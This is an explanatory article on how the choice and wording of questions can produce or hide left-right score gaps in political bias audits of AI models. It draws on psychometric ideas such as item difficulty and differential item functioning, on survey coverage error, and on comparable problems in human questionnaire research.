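# How question writing and question selection create left-right gaps in political bias audits of AI models

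## What a left-right score gap contains

In a political bias audit, researchers put political questions to a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok), score its answers, and report how far they favour the left or the right. They often report a single number per model, called the score gap. The gap is either the model's average score on questions from the right minus its average on questions from the left or, for a questionnaire, its net position on a left-right scale.

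A left-right score gap may partly reflect the model itself, but it can also come from the choice of topics and the wording of the questions. If the questions from one side happen to be harder to answer well, even a model with no political leaning will show a gap.

These numbers matter in the United States because a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing rules so that contracts include this requirement.

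### Three kinds of audit

The most familiar audits use a fixed questionnaire written for people. The auditor shows the model each question and its permitted answers, then scores the choices as a pollster would score a person's. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test (a quiz on economic and social views), 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology, and 1,540 from Pew's American Trends Panel survey. All six came out left of centre on every instrument. They scored between −1.23 and −0.42 on a Compass scale from −2 to +2, and were closer to Democratic than to Republican respondents on 57 to 63% of the panel questions. But results can differ between tests. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots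 and found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier study, yet Pew's 16-question quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models which looked left-wing on a Swiss questionnaire looked centrist when they voted on real referendums.

People rarely give chatbots multiple-choice quizzes, so other auditors ask open-ended questions and have a person or another model grade the answers for slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. In a study that Stanford's business school describes, more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers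 to 30 questions, and on 18 of the questions they saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reused those questions on newer models for The Washington Post. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, took questions from Reddit posts and asked 7,434 people whether they approved of the models' answers, to compare approval on the two sides of each issue. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish issues. The models often landed near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

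Paired prompts are two requests on one topic, one from each political side, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and a request to argue for the Republicans'. A grader then compares the two answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports on 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. Its main measure, even-handedness, is whether both answers offer similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs subjects that play similar roles on the two sides, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and uses a grader to look for one-sided rhetoric. No leading model tested scored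 above 47.4% on this measure. These measures show how closely two answers match but not which side got the better one, so an auditor who wants a score gap has to average the scores for left and right answers separately.

### Items, traits and difficulty

In psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, an item is one question, statement or prompt, and the item writer is the person, team or model that drafted it. An item is left-coded if it asks for a position that people associate with the left, or if the scoring key counts it as left; right-coded items are defined the same way. The construct is the property that the test is meant to measure, and auditors choose different ones. Törnberg and Schimmel measured closeness to the supporters of a party, OpenAI measured objectivity, and Stray and colleagues measured approval from both sides. Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed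 definition. Two teams can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either having made a mistake.

Psychometricians treat a construct as a latent trait, a property of the test taker that they cannot observe directly and so estimate from the pattern of its answers. Item response theory is the family of statistical models that connects traits to answers. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) define an item's difficulty as the level of the trait at which the test taker has an even chance of giving the answer coded as 1. A test taker needs more ability to have an even chance of solving a hard sum than an easy one. Similarly, it needs more conviction to agree that a tax should be abolished than to agree that it should be cut slightly.

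Many bias audits grade the quality of an answer and not its position, so item difficulty needs a slightly wider meaning here. It is how hard an item makes it to give an answer that scores well, whatever the model's politics. One of OpenAI's immigration prompts asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. Another begins "Why are we funding racist border militarization" and goes on to mention dying children. A model has to deal with that accusation before it can answer evenly. Stray and colleagues found significantly lower approval for answers to charged prompts than for answers to neutral prompts on the same issues. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate the objectivity it wanted do not score zero for bias. Nobody suspects those answers of leaning, so the remaining score must come from the prompts or from the strictness of the grading.

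The model's lean is the part of a left-right score gap that would remain if the questions were fairly chosen and equally hard.

### An additive model of the score

Suppose that model $m$ receives a score between 0 and 1 on item $i$, and that higher is better. A simple account of where the score comes from is

$$\text{score}_{mi} = a_m + b_m x_i - d_i + e_{mi}$$

The term $a_m$ is the model's general level, which affects both sides equally. The marker $x_i$ is +1/2 for a right-coded item and −1/2 for a left-coded one. Item difficulty is $d_i$, and $e_{mi}$ is chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Because the two values of $x_i$ are one unit apart, the lean $b_m$ is how much better the model would do on right-coded than on left-coded items if all items were equally hard. A negative $b_m$ means the model leans left.

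On a questionnaire, agreement with the coded position replaces the score. In both cases, adding the effects as percentages is a simplification, because no score can exceed 100%. Psychometricians usually add such effects on a log-odds scale, but percentages make the argument easier to follow.

Write $\bar d_R$ and $\bar d_L$ for the average difficulty of the right-coded and left-coded items. The model's average score on the right-coded items is $a_m + b_m/2 - \bar d_R$, and on the left-coded items it is $a_m - b_m/2 - \bar d_L$, with some noise in each. Subtract the second from the first. The general level drops out, the two halves of the lean add up, and what remains is

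$$\text{gap}_m = b_m - (\bar d_R - \bar d_L) + \text{noise}$$

An auditor can reduce the noise by putting each question to the model many times, although a small set of items adds its own sampling error. Repetition does not change the term in brackets. If the right-coded items are harder, they stay harder on every run, so the auditor gets a very precise estimate of a gap that still includes the difference in difficulty.

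Experimental psychologists often use the same layout. He and Lee (2022), in *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli*, call it a non-repeated item design: every participant goes through both conditions, but each item belongs to only one. In their example, 26 people respond to the names of bugs and fruits, and "ants" can appear only in the bug condition. He and Lee found this design in 25 of the 145 papers in one year of a leading journal. Their statistical model has the same components as the equation above, including a separate slope for each participant, and software can fit it to estimate the effect of the condition. However, the model yields an estimate only because it assumes that the item effects within each condition average to zero. In a bias audit, this amounts to assuming that the left-coded and right-coded items are equally hard on average,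 which is the point in dispute.

### Why one model and one set of items cannot settle it

If we add any number $c$ to the model's lean, add $c/2$ to the difficulty of every right-coded item, and subtract $c/2$ from the difficulty of every left-coded item, the equation predicts exactly the same scores. So for any lean that an auditor infers from the scores, a different lean with a different set of difficulties fits them equally well.

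The same problem arises when psychometricians compare two groups of people. A real difference between the groups on the trait is called impact. An item shows differential item functioning, or DIF, when members of the two groups who are equal on the trait tend to answer it differently. Wallin and Huang show that a constant can move from impact to DIF without changing the distribution of answers, and *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) states that without further assumptions the two are "impossible to disentangle". In a bias audit the two groups consist of questions instead of people, but a constant can move between lean and difficulty in the same way. Psychometricians separate impact from DIF with anchor items, which they assume to be free of DIF and use to put both groups on one scale. An auditor likewise needs some knowledge of difficulty that does not come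 from the scores being analyzed.

Suppose two item writers draw topics from the same list. The first writes right-coded items that are 15 percentage points harder than the left-coded ones, perhaps because they are more heated. A model with no lean then scores 85% on the left-coded items and 70% on the right-coded ones, and the auditor reports a 15-point gap in favour of the left. The second writer makes the left-coded items harder by the same amount, so the auditor reports a 15-point gap in favour of the right.

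| Items | Model's lean | Harder side | Left score | Right score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | none | right, by 0.15 | 85% | 70% | −15 points |
| Equally hard items | 0.15 to the left | neither | 85% | 70% | −15 points |
| Second writer | none | left, by 0.15 | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Second writer | 0.15 to the left | left, by 0.15 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 |

The auditor gets identical scores in the top two rows, although the model leans in only one of them. In the bottom row, the second writer's items completely hide a real lean, so a gap of zero doesn't prove neutrality either.

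Published results are open to the same doubt. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative prompts did. This could be because the models go along more readily with liberal users or because the liberal prompts were more provocative, and the scores fit both explanations.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Now give the same items to a second model, $n$, and subtract one gap from the other:

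$$\text{gap}_m - \text{gap}_n = b_m - b_n + \text{noise}$$

The difficulty term is the same in both models' gaps, so it cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. Suppose a second model leans 0.10 further left than the neutral model in the table. On the first writer's items it scores 90% and 65%, a gap of −25 points, compared with −15 for the neutral model. On the second writer's items it scores 75% and 80%, a gap of +5, compared with +15. Both models appear to lean left on the first writer's items and right on the second writer's, but the difference between them is 10 points on both sets.

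The Danish statistician Georg Rasch built a theory of measurement on this kind of cancellation. In 1951 he had to trace the reading progress of 125 former pupils, whose raw error counts were not comparable because they had been tested on harder texts as they grew older. He modelled the expected number of errors as a property of the reader times a property of the text, so the ratio between two readers' expected errors is the same on every text. In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch (1977) generalises the idea and calls a comparison of two test takers "specifically objective" if it does not depend on the items. He warns that when a comparison does depend on them, the conclusions about people depend on which items the tester happened to choose.

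*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question, because this reduces noise when the models agree to some extent on which questions are easy and which are hard. The difficulty term is guaranteed to cancel only if each question is equally hard for both models, apart from a difference that is the same for every question.

In Stray and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4's default answers received average approval of 0.72 on the liberal side of the issues and 0.60 on the conservative side, a gap of −0.12. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer the same prompts with one short paragraph for each side, and the gap for those answers was −0.01. The questions and the pool of raters were the same, so a fault in either should have affected both kinds of answer. About 0.11 of the gap therefore plausibly comes from how GPT-5.4 answers by default.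 The comparison doesn't fully remove the effect of the questions, because charged prompts lowered approval of default answers in particular, but it is better evidence of a liberal lean than the −0.12 gap alone.

Rankings can therefore be sounder than absolute verdicts if the equal-difficulty condition holds, but it can easily fail. Suppose the first writer's right-coded items are mostly about immigration, and the left-leaning model's developer has trained it with special care on that subject, so that for this model they are only 0.05 harder than the left-coded items. The model now scores 90% on the left-coded items and 75% on the right-coded ones. Its gap is −15 points, the same as the neutral model's, so the results no longer show the real difference between the two.

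Grok is a likely real-world example of this arithmetic. Its average gap in Stray and colleagues' study was −0.01, but it won more approval from the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and more from the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. An auditor who asked only about the last three issues could place Grok well to the right of a model that it would resemble on the first three. Auditors have to test whether the same items are hard for both models. Item response theory supplies some of the tools, and *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate bias in language models while accounting for each item's difficulty.

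## Human questionnaires whose group gaps came from their items

Psychologists who compare liberals with conservatives, or religious people with secular ones, also have to separate real differences from those created by faulty items. They have had decades to rewrite suspect items, test them on new samples and see which gaps disappear.

Quillette's *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (2021), a polemical essay by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, describes how rewriting a questionnaire about authoritarianism reversed its result. Conservatives used to score higher than liberals on such questionnaires. In one item, people were asked whether they agreed that the country would be great if people honoured "the ways of our forefathers", did what the authorities told them and got rid of the "rotten apples". Conway and colleagues kept the sentence's structure but changed the content to honouring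 "progressive thinking", obeying "the best liberal authorities" and getting rid of religious and conservative rotten apples. Liberals scored higher on the rewritten scale. The old gap therefore depended partly on the content of the items. This doesn't prove that the two sides are equally authoritarian, because only the new item specifies who the rotten apples are, so the two versions may not be equally hard to agree with.

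### The open-minded thinking scale

Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own views, consider alternatives and wait for the evidence before reaching a conclusion. Since 1997, Stanovich and his colleagues have measured it with a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "A person should always consider new possibilities". High scorers tend to do better on reasoning tests and to be less superstitious. Other researchers then began using the scale to compare believers with non-believers and the left with the right.

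*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reports that Piazza and Landy found a correlation of −0.58 between open-minded thinking and self-reported religiosity, and one of −0.70 between open-minded thinking and the view that morality rests on divine authority. Other teams found similar figures. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and social psychologists already consider 0.3 large. Stanovich's group had asked about religion in more than a dozen studies and had consistently found weaker correlations, between −0.25 and −0.40.

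The other teams had shortened the scale, which changed its mix of items. Stanovich and Toplak suspected the belief-revision items, which ask what a person should do when evidence conflicts with a belief. Stanovich's group had added nine of these in 1999.

| Version of the scale | Items | Belief-revision items | Correlation with measures of religiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanovich's group, 2007 | 41 | 10 (24%) | −0.25 to −0.40 across the group's versions |
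| Stanovich's group, 2016 | 30 | 9 (30%) | as above |
| Baron and colleagues, 2015 | 8 | 4 (50%) | −0.61 |
| Bronstein and colleagues, 2019 | 8 | 5 (63%) | −0.67 |
| Piazza and Landy, 2013 | 7 | 5 (71%) | −0.58 to −0.70 |

Suppose that religious people would score $t$ points lower than secular people on items that are equally hard for both, and that each belief-revision item costs them a further $h$ points. If such items make up a share $p$ of the scale, the gap in average scores is

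$$\text{gap} = t + p\,h$$

The same people would then show a gap of $t + 0.24h$ on the 41-item version and $t + 0.71h$ on the seven-item version. The table fits this account only roughly, because the teams also measured religiosity in different ways. It gave Stanovich and Toplak reason to suspect the items, but it did not prove the account.

One of the items read "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". Another, which lowered the score of anyone who agreed, read "One should disregard evidence that conflicts with your established beliefs". Neither item specifies a belief. Stanovich and Toplak argue that a secular person will think of something trivial, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coke, and happily agree to revise it, while a religious person is more likely to think of belief in God. They suggest asking the secular person about the belief that it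 was right to vote against Donald Trump in 2020, and doubt that the person would still be so eager to revise. The items show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that two equally open-minded people answer differently, in this case because they have different beliefs in mind.

The researchers took about twenty years to notice the fault in their items. Everyone who wrote the items was secular, and Stanovich and Toplak admit that they would have found the fault sooner if the correlation had pointed the other way. Item writers can evidently create a gap without meaning to, because none of them reads the question as the other group does.

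The 13-item scale in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* no longer contains the word "belief". It replaces "established beliefs" with "current opinions". The statement that beliefs should always be revised is now "People should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information". The item about whether "certain beliefs" are too important to abandon now refers to "certain opinions".

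Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) tested this change directly in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*. They randomly gave 539 Americans an eight-item scale about either "beliefs" or "opinions" and compared the correlations.

| Correlation of open-mindedness with | "Beliefs" wording | "Opinions" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| Traditional moral values | −0.37 | −0.17 |
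| Conservative opinions | −0.55 | −0.36 |
| Belief in the paranormal | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −0.20 | −0.25 |

The correlations with religion and traditional values fell by half, but those with paranormal and conspiracy beliefs, in the last two rows, held up. If the new wording had merely made the scale a worse measure of open-mindedness, all five correlations should have shrunk. The comparison is imperfect because Pennycook and colleagues also rewrote one item more thoroughly. They also point out that people may just be more willing to change an opinion, which can be a matter of taste, than a belief about facts.

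Stanovich and Toplak now estimate that the true correlation with religiosity is −0.20 to −0.30. The difference from −0.65 is larger than it looks, because random error in two questionnaires weakens the correlation between them. To correct for this, psychologists divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If both scales had a reliability of 0.7, an observed −0.25 would become −0.36, while an observed −0.70 would become −1.0, which would mean that religiosity and closed-mindedness were the same thing.

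A political gap also remained after the rewriting. When Stanovich and Toplak gave the 13-item version to about 680 people in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, liberals scored higher, with a correlation of 0.36. Versions without the word "belief" usually give correlations between 0.20 and 0.40. To test whether the scale simply measures liberalism, the researchers compared it with two authoritarianism scales. Liberals scored lower than conservatives on right-wing authoritarianism but higher on left-wing authoritarianism. Open-minded people scored lower on both, with correlations of −0.47 for the right-wing scale and −0.20 for the left-wing scale. If the open-mindedness scale simply measured liberalism, its correlation with left-wing authoritarianism should have been positive.

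Liberals still endorse open-mindedness more on the questionnaire, but we may be able to infer little from this gap about how either side treats evidence in a political argument. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side, and avoiding it is close to the definition of open-minded thinking. Yet Stanovich and Toplak report that people who score high on the questionnaire avoid it no better than low scorers, and that conservatives show no more of it than liberals.

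### The choice of conspiracy theories

Since the historian Richard Hofstadter published *The Paranoid Style* in 1964, many researchers have argued that conservatives are more prone to conspiracy theories than liberals. Stanovich writes in his essay that it is "trivially easy" to choose theories that produce a correlation in either direction. A team of political scientists tested how much the result depends on that choice. They used 20 American surveys from 2012 to 2021, with 37,776 respondents, and surveys of another 26,416 people in 20 other countries.

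They first compared belief in 52 conspiracy theories with party and ideology in the United States. Republicans and conservatives were more likely to believe that Barack Obama was born abroad or that global warming is a hoax. Democrats and liberals were more likely to believe that Donald Trump is a Russian asset or that the Koch brothers, who funded conservative causes, control the world. Many theories had no political slant, including those about the Kennedy assassination and fluoride, and one that researchers had invented, in which the government promotes compact fluorescent light bulbs because they make people obedient. A researcher could therefore find more conspiracy belief on the right or on the left, depending on which theories the questionnaire included.

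None of the 11 theories that the team asked about in all 20 foreign countries correlated with ideology in the same direction everywhere. The climate hoax theory, which is more popular on the right in the United States, was significantly more popular on the left in Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The same item can therefore be right-coded in one country and left-coded in another. Averaged over all theories and countries, the correlation with right-wing ideology was only 0.03.

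Someone still had to choose the 52 theories, and the researchers concede that no representative set of conspiracy theories exists. They tried two ways around this problem. In one, they wrote five accusations, such as that a party's leaders were plotting with large banks to lie about the economy, and varied only the party. They randomly assigned people to the Democratic or the Republican version in two surveys, which gave ten comparisons. Both sides were more willing to suspect the other party. The link between party loyalty and suspicion was equally strong for both versions in five comparisons. In the other five, it was stronger when Republicans were accused, which means Democrats were more partisan in those five.

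The team's other approach was to use four general statements that named no conspiracy theory, such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places", in 18 surveys with 31,741 respondents. Agreement had an average correlation of 0.04 with conservatism and 0.03 with Republican identification. In the eight surveys that also measured policy positions, the average correlation with conservative positions was slightly higher, at 0.09. On a scale from 1 to 5, Republicans' average rose from 3.13 in 2012 to 3.51 in October 2016, when Trump was campaigning with conspiracy theories, and was back at 3.17 two years later. Democrats stayed at about 3.2 throughout, so data from 2016 alone would have shown a real gap that was mostly gone by 2018.

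General measures have not ended the dispute, however. In *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not*, conservatism correlated at 0.21 to 0.31 with a different general questionnaire in two studies, and leaving out the one item that mentions government did not change the result. The upper figure is higher than any correlation with ideology in the 18 surveys. Different samples, years or statements could explain the difference, so a questionnaire that names no theory isn't automatically neutral.

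### Whose enemies are on the list

Prejudice researchers often ask people how warmly they feel towards various social groups. For a long time such studies found that conservatives were colder, but many of the groups were ones that liberals tend to sympathise with. Chambers and colleagues (2013) and Brandt and colleagues (2014) looked at a wider range of groups. Stanovich and Toplak, quoted in The College Fix's *Study finds need for intellectual diversity in psychological sciences*, summarise this research as showing that the links between intolerance and conservatism "virtually disappear once a more diverse range of social groups are included". Liberals were intolerant too, but towards businesspeople, Christian fundamentalists, the wealthy and the military.

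The arithmetic is the same as for a bias audit with a lopsided list of topics. Suppose each side rates the other side's groups 20 points colder than its own. If eight of the ten groups on the list belong to the left, conservatives' ratings will be colder by 16 points on average and liberals' by 4, so conservatives will look more prejudiced by 12 points. If eight belong to the right, liberals will look more prejudiced by the same amount, and with five of each there will be no gap.

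A critic could reply that coldness towards an ethnic minority counts as prejudice but coldness towards the wealthy does not. Rebalancing the list of groups cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what prejudice means. If prejudice means dislike of any group, the old gap came from the items, but if it means dislike of disadvantaged groups, the old lists may have been right to leave out the wealthy, and the gap remains valid.

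### Gaps that balanced raters did not remove

Some differences between left and right have remained after serious attempts to remove them. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Trump supporters had shared more links to news sites that fact-checkers rated as untrustworthy than Biden supporters had. They were also 4.4 times as likely to be suspended, but because of the difference in sharing, that gap alone doesn't show that Twitter was biased.

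To address the objection that fact-checkers lean left, the researchers also used trust ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By these ratings, Trump supporters still shared more low-quality news, according to Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation news consumption and content moderation*. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reports that the difference remained even when only Republicans rated the sites. Mosleh and colleagues found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

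This is much better evidence of a real difference than a correlation with a questionnaire, because the users chose which links to share and people on the side that scored worse rated the news sites. However, the ratings apply to whole sites, so a false story on a trusted site counts as high-quality news. Mosleh and colleagues argue that a neutral policy against misinformation would lead to more suspensions on the right, but they don't claim that Twitter's policy was neutral. In psychometric terms, they found impact, which could produce unequal suspensions without any DIF.

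Attitudes to science are a mixed case. Pennycook and colleagues deliberately added statements about genetically modified food, vaccines, technology and modern medicine, on which they expected liberals to do worse. In their first study, of 375 people recruited online, conservatives were more likely to give the less scientific answer on all nine statements. Because that sample had few conservatives, they repeated the study with a more representative one and added four statements, on nuclear power, "detox" treatments, the role of genes in success and the heritability of intelligence. Nuclear power was the only topic on which liberals were less scientific, and the correlation was weak, at 0.09.

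Stanovich argues in an essay that Democrats become the "party of science denial" when the subject is the heritability of intelligence. Pennycook and colleagues found no significant difference between liberals and conservatives on a statement about that subject, and the small correlation was in the opposite direction to Stanovich's claim. Two rounds of items chosen to embarrass the left failed to reverse the gap.

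In the second study, six of the 13 statements had no significant link with ideology. The strongest links were for the statements on global warming (−0.37), the Big Bang (−0.29) and evolution (−0.27). Stanovich cites Dan Kahan's work on tests of scientific knowledge. When Kahan removed the items on climate change and evolution, the correlation between scores and liberalism fell and the test became more valid, because people answer those items partly to show which side they are on. A test writer who relies on these topics will exaggerate a difference that is weak on other topics.

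### What separates the two kinds of gap

Gaps vanished or reversed when researchers changed a feature of the items that one side had a special reason to accept or reject, such as the party accused of a plot or the social group to be judged. Other gaps remained after tests that could have eliminated them. Republican raters did not trust the sites that Trump supporters shared, liberals did not reject the heritability of intelligence, and the liberal advantage in open-mindedness remained after the word "belief" was removed.

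Dropping every item on which two groups differ removes real differences along with false ones, so it doesn't test whether the items caused the gap. Psychometricians raised this objection to the Golden Rule settlement of 1984, an agreement to prefer insurance-exam questions with small gaps between Black and white candidates. Pennycook and colleagues had a better check. Their reworded scale still predicted paranormal and conspiracy beliefs, so they knew that fixing the fault had not stopped the scale from measuring the trait.

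A gap can also be partly real. When Pennycook and colleagues changed "beliefs" to "opinions", about half of the correlation with religious belief remained, as did roughly two thirds of the correlation with conservative opinions. An auditor who finds a fault in a set of political questions therefore has to correct it and measure again before concluding that the model has no lean.

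## Which questions get in

An auditor can ask a language model only some of the possible political questions, perhaps a few dozen or a few thousand. The choice of questions can decide which side looks worse, as with the lists of conspiracy theories and social groups. Pollsters face a similar problem when choosing whom to interview, and survey methodologists have worked out how such choices go wrong.

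### From sampling people to sampling questions

The target population of a poll is the group that the pollster wants to describe, such as all adults in Belgium. Pollsters rarely have a complete list of such a group, so they draw people from a sampling frame, which might be a register of telephone numbers. If the adults who are missing from the register hold different opinions, the poll has a coverage error:

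$$\text{coverage error} = m\,(\bar y_{\text{in}} - \bar y_{\text{out}})$$

Here $m$ is the share of the target population that the frame leaves out, and the two averages are for the people inside and outside the frame. The sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger sample from the same register would not help.

A bias audit has coverage error when it leaves out some of the questions people ask, much as a survey does when it leaves out some of the population. Suppose that 30% of the political questions people put to chatbots are on topics an auditor left out. If a model's score gap is −20 points on the included topics and zero on the others, its gap over all the questions is −14 points. The auditor reports −20, so the coverage error is 0.3 × (−20 − 0), or −6 points.

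Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by weighting. If young adults make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each young respondent counts double. An auditor can weight topics the same way, but only topics with at least one item, and a few heavily weighted items can dominate the score.

Before doing any of this, an auditor has to decide which set of questions the score should represent, such as the questions users type, the decisions legislatures make, or the issues on which parties disagree. The same model can have a different gap on each set, and all of the figures can be correct.

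OpenAI has published bias figures for both its own test prompts and real ChatGPT traffic. On the test prompts, its o3 model received a bias score of 0.138 out of 1. Applying the same method to a sample of the traffic, the company estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. But most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were about politics and one in 100 of those were slanted, the overall rate would be 0.01%. The traffic figure estimates how often users run into bias, while the test score measures how a model behaves once someone has raised a political subject, often angrily.

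### Six sampling frames

| Frame | Who chose the items | What they chose them for |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | The makers of a website | Placing visitors on an economic and a social axis |
| Voting advice statements | Mostly political scientists, sometimes after consulting the parties | Showing voters which party is closest to them |
| Pew survey items | Pew's researchers | Following American public opinion |
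| Party platforms | The parties, then OpenAI's staff | Winning elections, then testing a chatbot |
| Chat logs | Users, then researchers who filtered the logs | Getting help from a chatbot, then testing one |
| Parliamentary motions | Members of parliament | Pressing the government to act or taking a public position |

Most of these people did not have language models in mind, and their purposes affected which topics got in.

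Of the 62 statements in the Political Compass, 43 affect only the social axis, 18 affect only the economic axis, and one affects neither. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out this scoring in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. The website gives economic statements more weight to compensate. On a scale from −10 to 10, moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, against 0.47 points for a social statement. A model's economic position therefore depends on fewer statements than its social position, and has 2.5 times the variance if the model answers at random.

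Six of the statements are about sex, only one mentions immigrants, and none mentions guns. As far as Debevc and colleagues know, nobody has substantially revised the statements since 2001. They also see no reason to think that the centre of the compass matches average opinion in any country.

The statements are also unbalanced in direction. Törnberg and Schimmel found that agreement counts as right-wing on 36 of them and as left-wing on 20, while six have no clear political content. A model that mildly agreed with everything would score (36 − 20)/62, or +0.26, on their scale from −2 to +2. All six models they tested scored left of centre, so this imbalance can't explain their lean and may have hidden part of it.

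Builders of voting advice applications want statements that cover many topics, address the important issues and separate the parties. In *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave coded 954 statements from 26 such tools in nine countries and compared them with the parties' manifestos where they had the data. The first two aims conflicted. The economy took up 23% of the manifestos but only 4% of the statements. Taxes and public finances took up 5% of the manifestos and 14% of the statements, so part of the mismatch may depend on how the coders separated the two topics. But ethical and religious questions were also over-represented, making up 4% of the manifestos and 11% of the statements. Across 13 topics, the correlation between a topic's share of the manifestos and its share of the statements was −0.18, statistically indistinguishable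 from zero.

Writing more statements about the economy would be a better remedy than weighting the existing ones, because weighting can make the score much less precise. In a tool with 36 statements, 4% is one or two statements. If a single statement about the economy counts for 23% of the score and the other 35 share the rest equally, the weighted score is about as precise as an unweighted score from 14 statements. Survey methodologists calculate this effective sample size by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights.

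Builders met the third aim, separating the parties, most fully. Van Camp and colleagues found that 93% of the statements set at least one party apart from the others. Builders discard a statement if all parties agree on it, because it doesn't help voters choose. As a result, an auditor who borrows the statements will rarely see how a model handles matters on which left and right agree.

Party platforms also favour disputed subjects, since a party uses its platform to tell voters what it would do differently. OpenAI took its 100 topics from the platforms of the major American parties and added cultural topics such as gender roles and parenting. Every topic counts equally, however often users raise it. Two of the five prompts on each topic are emotionally charged, so such prompts make up 40% of the average score, although OpenAI says that its neutral and slightly slanted prompts are closer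 to typical use. This weighting is reasonable for a stress test, but a score meant to represent normal use would need different weights.

Pew's researchers write questions about whatever they are studying at the time, and they often devote much of a survey to one subject, such as guns or online privacy. Törnberg and Schimmel used 1,540 items from 15 Pew surveys between 2017 and 2021. How often a subject appears among those items depends on what Pew was studying in those years, and issues that became controversial later are missing.

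### Questions that people really asked

Chat logs seem the natural source of questions for an auditor who wants to know what users experience. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 1.77 million opening prompts from five sets of chatbot conversations. They kept the English ones and removed those that were obviously irrelevant, such as programming requests, which left 408,100. They then used GPT-4 to identify 32,100 of these as related to political issues, and software to group similar prompts.

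About 39% of the political prompts did not fit into any group and were dropped at this stage. A group needed at least 15 prompts, so rare issues were excluded. The researchers then reviewed the 396 groups by hand and removed spam, groups whose prompts shared only a format, and predictions of future events. They also removed 39 groups of very toxic prompts, including one described as "Anti-LGBTQ sentiments". There are good reasons not to test models on such requests, but removing them leaves some of the most hostile things users ask out of the frame, and these may not come equally from the left and the right.

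The researchers took one issue from each of the 212 remaining groups. They combined each issue with three framings (neutral, positive and negative) and 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", which produced 2,490,576 prompts. Every issue gets the same number of prompts, although the original groups ranged in size from 15 to 540. An issue that users raised 36 times as often as another has the same weight when the researchers count the issues on which a model takes a consistent position. They also point out that 25 of the issues concern crime or hateful ideology, including murder and fascism, on which few people would want a model to be neutral.

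The logs themselves are uneven. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) sorted IssueBench's political prompts on six topics and found 324 about the adoption of AI and 150 about immigration, but only four about the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, because the logs predate it. Among users who shared or asked for an opinion on immigration, 44 took one side and 10 the other. Only nine of the immigration prompts asked for help with writing, the task IssueBench tests. Chalkidis doesn't consider the logs representative of real traffic. Many of the prompts come from visitors to a site that hosts many models, or from people who installed a browser plugin to share their conversations, and neither group necessarily resembles the average user.

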